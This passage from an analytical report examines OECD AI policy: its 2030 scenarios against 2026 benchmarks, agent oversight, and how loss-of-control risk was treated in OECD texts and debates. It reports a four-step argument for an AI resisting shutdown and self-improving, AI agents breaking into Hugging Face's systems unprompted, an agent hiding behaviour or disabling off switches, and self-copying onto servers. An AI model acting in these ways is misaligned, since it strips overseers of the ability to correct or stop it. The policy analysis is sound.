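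The annex lists the longest software task as 137 minutes in a table but 217 minutes in the text. The second figure is probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. The projections use the correct figure.

### What tests showed in 2026

Software results soon exceeded the projections. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and GPT-5, the model from August 2025, scored 214 minutes on the new set (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*). At the OECD's rate of progress, the best model would have reached about 428 minutes, or seven hours, by March 2026. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated that month, reached at least 16 hours.

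That is more than two doublings in seven months, while the "continues" path has one doubling in that time and the "accelerates" path barely more than one. The "stalls" path would have ended at about seven hours. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the exact speed is uncertain. In June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, AI would reach the OECD's 43,830-minute limit in early 2028.

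Another test, ARC-AGI-3 from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. It is relevant to a weakness the OECD had stressed, AI's difficulty with new problems. When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. In September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

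AI improved just as fast in mathematics. The OECD had described steady progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, with scores rising from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

These results fit the "continues" and "accelerates" scenarios best. A general plateau soon after 2025 now looks very unlikely, at least for digital work. But none of the three tests measures robotics or group conversation, so "Digital-Only AI" fits the results about as well as the main "continues" scenario.

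The 16-hour figure is for tasks AI completes half the time, which is far from reliable. The OECD estimates that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time are five to ten times shorter, which would be roughly two or three hours. The OECD's indicators require robust performance, so a longer task horizon does not automatically raise a rating. Scores can also depend on the software around a model, as on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored clearly below human level with one setup and equal to it with another.

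Developers also tend to train for well-known tests, so a high score may overstate how well a model handles work that no test covers, such as teaching a class or designing a building for a client whose requirements keep changing.

The OECD's scenarios for 2030 explicitly allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau, so strong results in 2026 cannot show which path AI will have taken by the end of the decade. But those results do show that governments have less time to prepare for the faster paths than the original calculation implied.

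### The International AI Safety Report

The scenarios also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of evidence on advanced AI for governments, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. According to the OECD web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenario work provided "empirical foresight" for the report's safety assessment, but the page does not specify which findings the report used.

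The report and the OECD paper influenced each other. Five members of the report's writing team gave input on the OECD paper, and Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed for it. Any agreement between the two publications about the range of possible futures is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be.

### AI agents and oversight

Ten days after the scenarios, the OECD published a paper on agentic AI, the subject Rossi had introduced to the Expert Group in 2025. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is and the gaps* names Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, who also worked on the scenarios, as the paper's authors.

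The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (Aranda and Sugimoto, 2026) identifies the most common features in existing definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI", then matches them to the parts of the OECD's definition of an AI system. That definition already allows for different degrees of autonomy. If agents fit within it, laws with similar wording, such as the EU's AI Act, probably cover them without a new legal category.

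The paper's stated aims are clearer concepts and data on how many people use agents, not rules for overseeing them. A common vocabulary is useful because regulators must define agents before they can count or inspect them. But they must still decide how much an agent may do on its own.

The scenario paper is more helpful on this point because it describes what people do at each stage. The interviewed experts also noted that human involvement is partly a design choice, so a company could keep close control of a very capable system or give a weak one too much freedom.

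Close control can be expensive. Suppose an agent that handles customer refunds takes 2,000 actions a day, and an employee needs one minute to check each one. That is about 33 hours a day, or the work of four people. The company could instead let the agent approve refunds of up to $50 and send larger ones to a person. It would need far fewer employees to check the agent's work, but would depend on the agent to respect the limit.

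## How catastrophic and loss-of-control risk entered the OECD's work

The OECD's 2030 scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, but they don't address whether people could still control it. A closed workshop on future risks from AI had come closer to that question before the Expert Group existed. The OECD's AI unit and Strategic Foresight Unit held it on 20 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

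### The workshop of October 2022

The workshop was part of a project called "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks". The OECD summary lists nine staff members and eleven outside experts. Four of the eleven worked for AI companies: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Five came from organisations largely concerned with long-term or extreme risks, including the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The other two were an engineering professor and a director of a Washington think tank. Nobody on the list worked for a national government, a trade union or a civil rights group.

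The participants agreed that AI "could produce critical risks, including potential existential risks", and that these "merit the attention of governments". They argued mainly that it is easier to act early, because many of the risks grow steadily as systems become more capable and more widely used. They also thought that narrow systems, built for one kind of task, could pose such risks, so their case did not depend on anyone building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

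The experts cited seven current developments that worried them:

- AI in weapons, especially cyber weapons;
- mass persuasion;
- job losses;
- unreliable AI in places such as chemical and nuclear plants;
- governments and companies that use AI to gain power over citizens;
- people who trust AI too much;
- a web that fills up with poor machine-made text.

None of these involves a system that people try and fail to stop. In the closest cases, people give up control themselves, by letting weapons make life-or-death decisions or by following a system's advice without checking it.

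The technical part of the discussion came closer to loss of control. The experts expected a milestone when developers combined large models with reinforcement learning and let them act in the world, for example through the internet. Such agents might do things their users had not intended, and nobody had a robust method of aligning them. The forecast was good, since companies now sell agents of roughly this kind. But the summary does not explain step by step how a misaligned agent could cause a catastrophe, and the experts concluded that there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are".

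A note under the list of participants describes the workshop as "an initial scoping discussion" among experts on long-term risks, with broader input to follow. The note matters because people who have chosen to work on extreme risks will nearly always say that such risks deserve attention. But "merit the attention of governments" is a modest claim, and the finding did not commit any government to anything.

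The foresight unit's later programme, which looks like the project's successor, has almost the same title but replaces "existential risks" with "transformations". The new name suits the unit's broader interests and is easier to present to 38 governments.

### How the wording changed

| Date | Document | Who answers for it | Wording on the most serious risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Workshop summary | The Secretariat, reporting unnamed experts | "potential existential risks" |
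| 2023 | Concept note for the Expert Group | The Secretariat | AGI "should be planned for" |
| May 2024 | AI chapter of the *Digital Economy Outlook* | The Secretariat | AGI is "hypothetical and highly controversial" |
| May 2024 | Updated AI Principles | Member governments, by consensus | systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour" |
| November 2024 | Blog post on the report about future risks | The post's authors | "possible catastrophic consequences" |

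In one respect the concept note went further than the workshop, which had asked only for attention to the issue. In the note, the OECD called for action, claiming a "broad consensus among experts" for reducing AGI's risks "well ahead of its development". But the note had little standing, because it described a group that advises AIGO informally.

In the 2023 survey, according to the OECD chapter, some members of the group rated loss of control among the most important risks and others rated it among the least important. They agreed much more on a related item, the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human values, which ranked among the most important risks. A list built from averages tends to leave out items that divide opinion, which is probably why misaligned objectives became one of the ten priority risks and loss of control did not.

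Experts who agree on alignment may also disagree about loss of control. One can rate alignment highly because of biased hiring software while doubting that any system will ever escape control, and another can give the same score because she fears such an escape.

The chapter sets out the argument for worrying about loss of control in four steps:

1. AI systems can pursue an objective very efficiently, but in ways their developers did not foresee.
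2. To reach the objective, a system may adopt subgoals that conflict with what people want.
3. Being switched off would prevent it from reaching the objective, so it might resist.
4. If it could also improve itself, events might move too fast for people to regain control.

The OECD also reports three objections to this concern: AGI may be extremely hard to build, which would make the worry premature; the concepts lack agreed definitions; and there are few peer-reviewed articles on the subject. The last two are fair criticisms of the research, but they don't make the danger less likely.

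The OECD also describes AGI as the level of advancement "hypothesised as needed for such scenarios", whereas the experts at the 2022 workshop had thought that narrow systems could pose existential risks too. The added condition makes the danger look more distant. It also fits poorly with later events, because OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 and there was no agreement that they were AGI.

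The chapter repeats some of the workshop's language nearly word for word. Like the experts in 2022, it says that progress in AI capabilities has not been matched by progress in assuring safety. But where the workshop referred to critical risks "including potential existential risks", the chapter's key findings refer to critical risks "including spreading mis- and dis-information", a harm that already existed.

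In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU accepted stronger language when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in the UK. The declaration acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic harm", a phrase the OECD quotes in its chapter. Its signatories included China but not every OECD member, so it does not show that all 38 member governments would have accepted the same words in an OECD text.

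### The 2024 change to the Principles

The amended AI Principles have the mildest wording in the table but the most concrete requirement. Since May 2024 they have called for mechanisms to ensure that systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The 2019 safety principle had no such clause.

After a loss of control, people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Overriding, repairing and decommissioning a system are close to those three abilities, so governments have agreed by consensus, without using the term "loss of control", that people should keep them.

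The clause is still weak in practice. It applies only "as appropriate", and it sets no test for whether an off switch works. It's also hard to apply to some systems. A company can switch off a chatbot on its own servers in minutes, but once it has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. Either the clause does not apply to such models or their developers cannot comply with it, and governments left open which is the case.

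The clause takes effect when a system shows undesired behaviour, so it works only if somebody notices that behaviour. The mechanism would fail against an advanced AI system that concealed its behaviour or disabled the mechanism.

### Incident, hazard and disaster

Also in May 2024, the OECD published *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which proposes common definitions to governments. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

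If an AI agent gets into a power grid's control system without permission but does nothing there, the event is a hazard. If the agent cuts off a factory for an afternoon, the event is an incident. If it leaves a region without power for three weeks and the region needs help from its neighbours, the event is a disaster.

These definitions grade events by harm, but loss of control concerns who is in charge, and it can happen without causing harm. An agent might copy itself onto servers around the world, where nobody can remove it, and then sit idle. People would have lost control of it completely, but under the definitions this would be a hazard, or at most a serious hazard, the same broad category as a near miss with a delivery robot. A country that wanted early warning of loss of control would need to record such events separately.

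A large advantage of the definitions is that people can use them without believing in AGI. A government that considers the idea of existential risk absurd can still report that an agent entered a system without permission.

### The dispute of June 2024

A month after these texts came out, the Expert Group argued at its 25 June meeting about how much attention AGI deserved. According to the OECD summary, the subject came up throughout the meeting. One of Rossi's earlier proposals for the group's second year was to study subjects on which members disagreed, such as "loss of control" scenarios, so that policymakers could see the different sides.

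Several members wanted to go further and asked what would happen if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some company leaders and experts had predicted, and how governments could prepare. They called for a dedicated workstream with scenarios on alignment and on the risk that people would struggle to keep control of AGI. The case for starting early is that laws and institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty may not have time to build them.

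Several others thought AGI already got too much attention, in both its utopian and its doomsday versions. One member was willing to discuss it but not to let it dominate, and gave three reasons:

- people may have overestimated the first generative AI systems;
- narrow systems that never reach AGI could still pose tremendous challenges;
- big technology companies often drive the discussion to help them raise money.

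Another participant wanted to start with the risks that had the best evidence. Others preferred to study how people and machines could work together, alongside AGI or in place of it.

A third position was that AGI might not be a coherent concept, but governments still needed help with it because several companies had made it their stated mission. The OECD summary uses "several" for both supporters and critics, so it does not show which side was larger.

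The objection about fundraising is weaker than it sounds. A company seeking investors does gain if people think its product will transform the world, but the claim could still be true. The members who wanted the workstream were also asking for a study of how AI could escape control, which is a less obvious way to attract investors.

The worry about overestimation has held up least well. The best models of 2026 complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, far beyond what models could do when the member spoke. This progress weakens the idea that the early excitement was simply a mistake, though it does not show that such models will escape control.

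The demand for evidence is the hardest to answer. There are plenty of cases of biased hiring software to study, but a complete and permanent loss of control has never happened, and there might be no opportunity to learn from the first one. Ranking risks by past cases will therefore put loss of control last until it is too late, while ignoring evidence would let any imaginable disaster onto the list. As a middle way, the experts of 2022 had suggested tracking small failures that resemble loss of control, such as reward hacking. This gives sceptics something to measure and worried members an early warning.

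One member proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities leap ahead while problems such as made-up answers remain. The variants in the 2026 scenarios, such as "Forgetful AI", follow a similar idea and let the group study uneven progress without first settling the argument about AGI.

### 14 November 2024

The report on future risks came out on 14 November 2024, the day of the Expert Group's next meeting. The OECD abstract mentions neither catastrophe nor loss of control. The closest entry on the full list of ten risks is misaligned objectives, and the OECD blog post uses its phrase about catastrophe in discussing that risk.

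A policy that bears directly on loss of control also lost its place as a separate priority. According to the OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook* chapter, members surveyed in 2023 agreed on five solutions as the most important. Four of them have clear counterparts among the ten policy priorities of 2024: liability rules, disclosure, research on evaluating and securing AI, and red lines. The fifth, controlled training and deployment of high-risk models, has no heading of its own. The Secretariat may have folded it into risk management or left it to the threshold project that had started that summer. Either way, the ten priorities don't show how important the experts had considered it. Bans on advanced AI and international declarations on AGI had won less support from the start.

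The official OECD summary of the meeting contains neither "AGI" nor "loss of control". Daniel Faggella, a participant who runs the market research firm Emerj and joined the OECD's expert network in 2018, describes "a notable divide" over AGI in Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024). He writes that some participants were concerned about losing control of advanced systems, but the majority "were hesitant to prioritize this as a near-term focus".

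This is one man's impression, not the result of a vote or count. He also describes the discussion as unusually candid for the OECD, though the group had talked about AGI at length in June, and his page gives the dates of the GPAI plenary that came just before the meeting. His main claim is still plausible, because the group went on to choose scenarios about AI capabilities and effects on particular sectors, as one would expect if most members did not want to put loss of control first.

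Yoshua Bengio, who presented his draft international report on AI safety at the meeting, said that experts disagree about some risks mainly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. If he is right, the scenario work was a sensible choice, since agreeing on what AI could do by 2030 may help people agree on the danger. But some of the dispute is about whether a very capable system would resist control at all. Better forecasts of capability won't settle that question, and the published scenarios are not meant to do so.

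### Why the formal texts are milder

The idea of catastrophic and loss-of-control risk came into the OECD through particular people. Duncan Cass-Beggs led the foresight unit in 2022 and opened the workshop with the head of the AI unit. Hamish Hobbs attended for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on extreme risks from technology, among other things. By September 2023, according to the OECD, he had joined the foresight unit and was preparing the Expert Group's scenarios.

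This shows how concern about extreme risks could reach the Secretariat, but not that Longview paid for the work or shaped it. The outside supporter named in the workshop summary is the German Labour Ministry, where Schönstein had worked. The ministry backed a separate strand of AI foresight within a programme on work, productivity and skills.

The need for consensus among governments, however, can keep a subject out of formal OECD publications. In June 2024 Rossi proposed to reserve these for subjects with "the full buy-in of OECD members" and to use blog posts or working papers for exploratory ideas. The draft report on future risks also had to pass through AIGO before publication. Under these rules, a subject that divides both the experts and the governments will tend to end up in blog posts and meeting summaries, even if nobody tries to suppress it.

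In June members also warned against duplicating the work of the new AI safety institutes, and in November against duplicating GPAI's projects. The June warning is partly right, since the OECD has no laboratory and cannot test whether a model evades supervision. But governments need more than test results to decide how to act jointly, and only some countries have an institute. The OECD can bring many governments together, which is a reason for it to work on the policy side of loss of control. It has no defence remit, however, so it stays away from military uses, one of the first dangers listed at the 2022 workshop.

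The OECD exists mainly to improve economic policy, and its members judge it by that. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) is a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which invites parliamentarians from other OECD countries when it debates the OECD's work. The draft resolution covers productivity, skills, equality at work, copyright and journalism, and its passage on cybersecurity is mostly about people who scrape data to train AI. A report on the future of work would not be expected to include a chapter on catastrophic risk, but the parliamentarians' choice of that topic suggests that they look to the OECD mainly for economic advice on AI.

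On its AI Futures page, the OECD still reports that many experts worry about keeping increasingly general AI "safe and aligned with human values".

### The Secretary-General in India

OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann spoke at the AI summit in India on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the OECD published its 2030 scenarios. The only full record of his speech is an automatic transcript with some errors, which Digital Watch published as *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026).

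He began with growth, saying that strong adoption of AI could raise labour productivity by up to one percentage point a year over the next decade. He described the OECD's approach as "pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety". The main danger he discussed was job displacement, with about 27% of employment in the occupations at the highest risk of automation. He said AI agents needed better security, privacy and accuracy "to support further adoption".

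The transcript does not mention catastrophe, loss of control, or the scenario in which AI matches people at most or all cognitive tasks by 2030. In 2022 the OECD's invited experts had said it was time to start discussing extreme risks with governments, and this speech was an opportunity to do so. In seven minutes it had to leave out most of the OECD's work, and the host country had chosen impact as the theme, but speeches show what an organisation's leader thinks ministers want to hear.

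The OECD currently counts media reports of AI incidents and hazards, which, according to Cormann's figures, rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. Each event counts once, however serious it is.

The speech came five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it is not clear whether the OECD has since taken a position on that case. The OECD's existing tools can record the break-in, but the record would reveal little about it. In a month with 324 reports, it would make up about 0.3% of the total. Under the 2024 definitions, it counts as an incident if it harmed the company's property and as a hazard if it did not. Neither label would show that no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which is what made the case unusual.

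It would be more useful to add a few questions to the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents, covering whether the system acted outside its instructions, how long people took to notice, and whether they could stop it at once. The answers would let governments compare this break-in with later ones and see whether people were getting faster at stopping them.

### Does this work distract from present harms?

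Some experts argue that attention to hypothetical AGI distracts from harms that people suffer now, a criticism the OECD reported in its *Digital Economy Outlook* chapter. The evidence mostly suggests that this has not happened at the OECD. All ten of the priority risks have examples today, and loss of control is not among the ten. The organisation has separate expert groups on incidents, on privacy, and on risk and accountability, and its main guidance for companies in 2026 deals with ordinary business conduct.

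Many of the measures also address both present harms and catastrophic risks. The 2022 workshop called for better incident tracking, limits on the power of a few companies, and ways to understand how models reach their outputs. The last would help a person wrongly refused a loan as much as someone worried about extinction.

The criticism of whom the OECD listens to is stronger. The 2022 workshop included no one to represent people already harmed by AI, and the organisers of the Expert Group later left out trade unions. It is a problem when a small group of specialists decides which risks reach ministers first. But that is a reason to invite more people, and dropping the subject of extreme risk would not fix the problem.

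### Is it too timid?

The opposite criticism is that the OECD has known about the problem since 2022 and has said less about it as the evidence has grown. Lawmakers elsewhere have been more direct. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, cites several recent legal frameworks on loss of control, including one from California. The California law counts a model that evades its developer's control among the possible causes of a catastrophe, and the EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess.

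Most EU countries belong to the OECD, so their governments can hardly object to the term in principle. California and the EU required developers to look for the danger and report what they found before experts had agreed on AGI. This is reasonable when experts are evenly split over whether the risk is grave or remote.

The OECD's caution is partly defensible. The organisation reaches governments that have no AI law, and a text they all accept, such as the clause on overriding and decommissioning AI, can do more than a bolder one that several refuse to sign. The OECD is also better off reporting that experts are divided than taking one side and losing the experts on the other.

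That defence applies better to the Principles than to the Secretariat's own papers, which do not need every government to endorse each line, so the criticism of timidity is the stronger of the two. The experts the OECD chose to survey split sharply over loss of control, and it reported this in a single sentence of a long chapter. It could have published the full distribution of scores, with each side's reasons, and defined loss of control alongside incident, hazard and disaster, without needing any new consensus.
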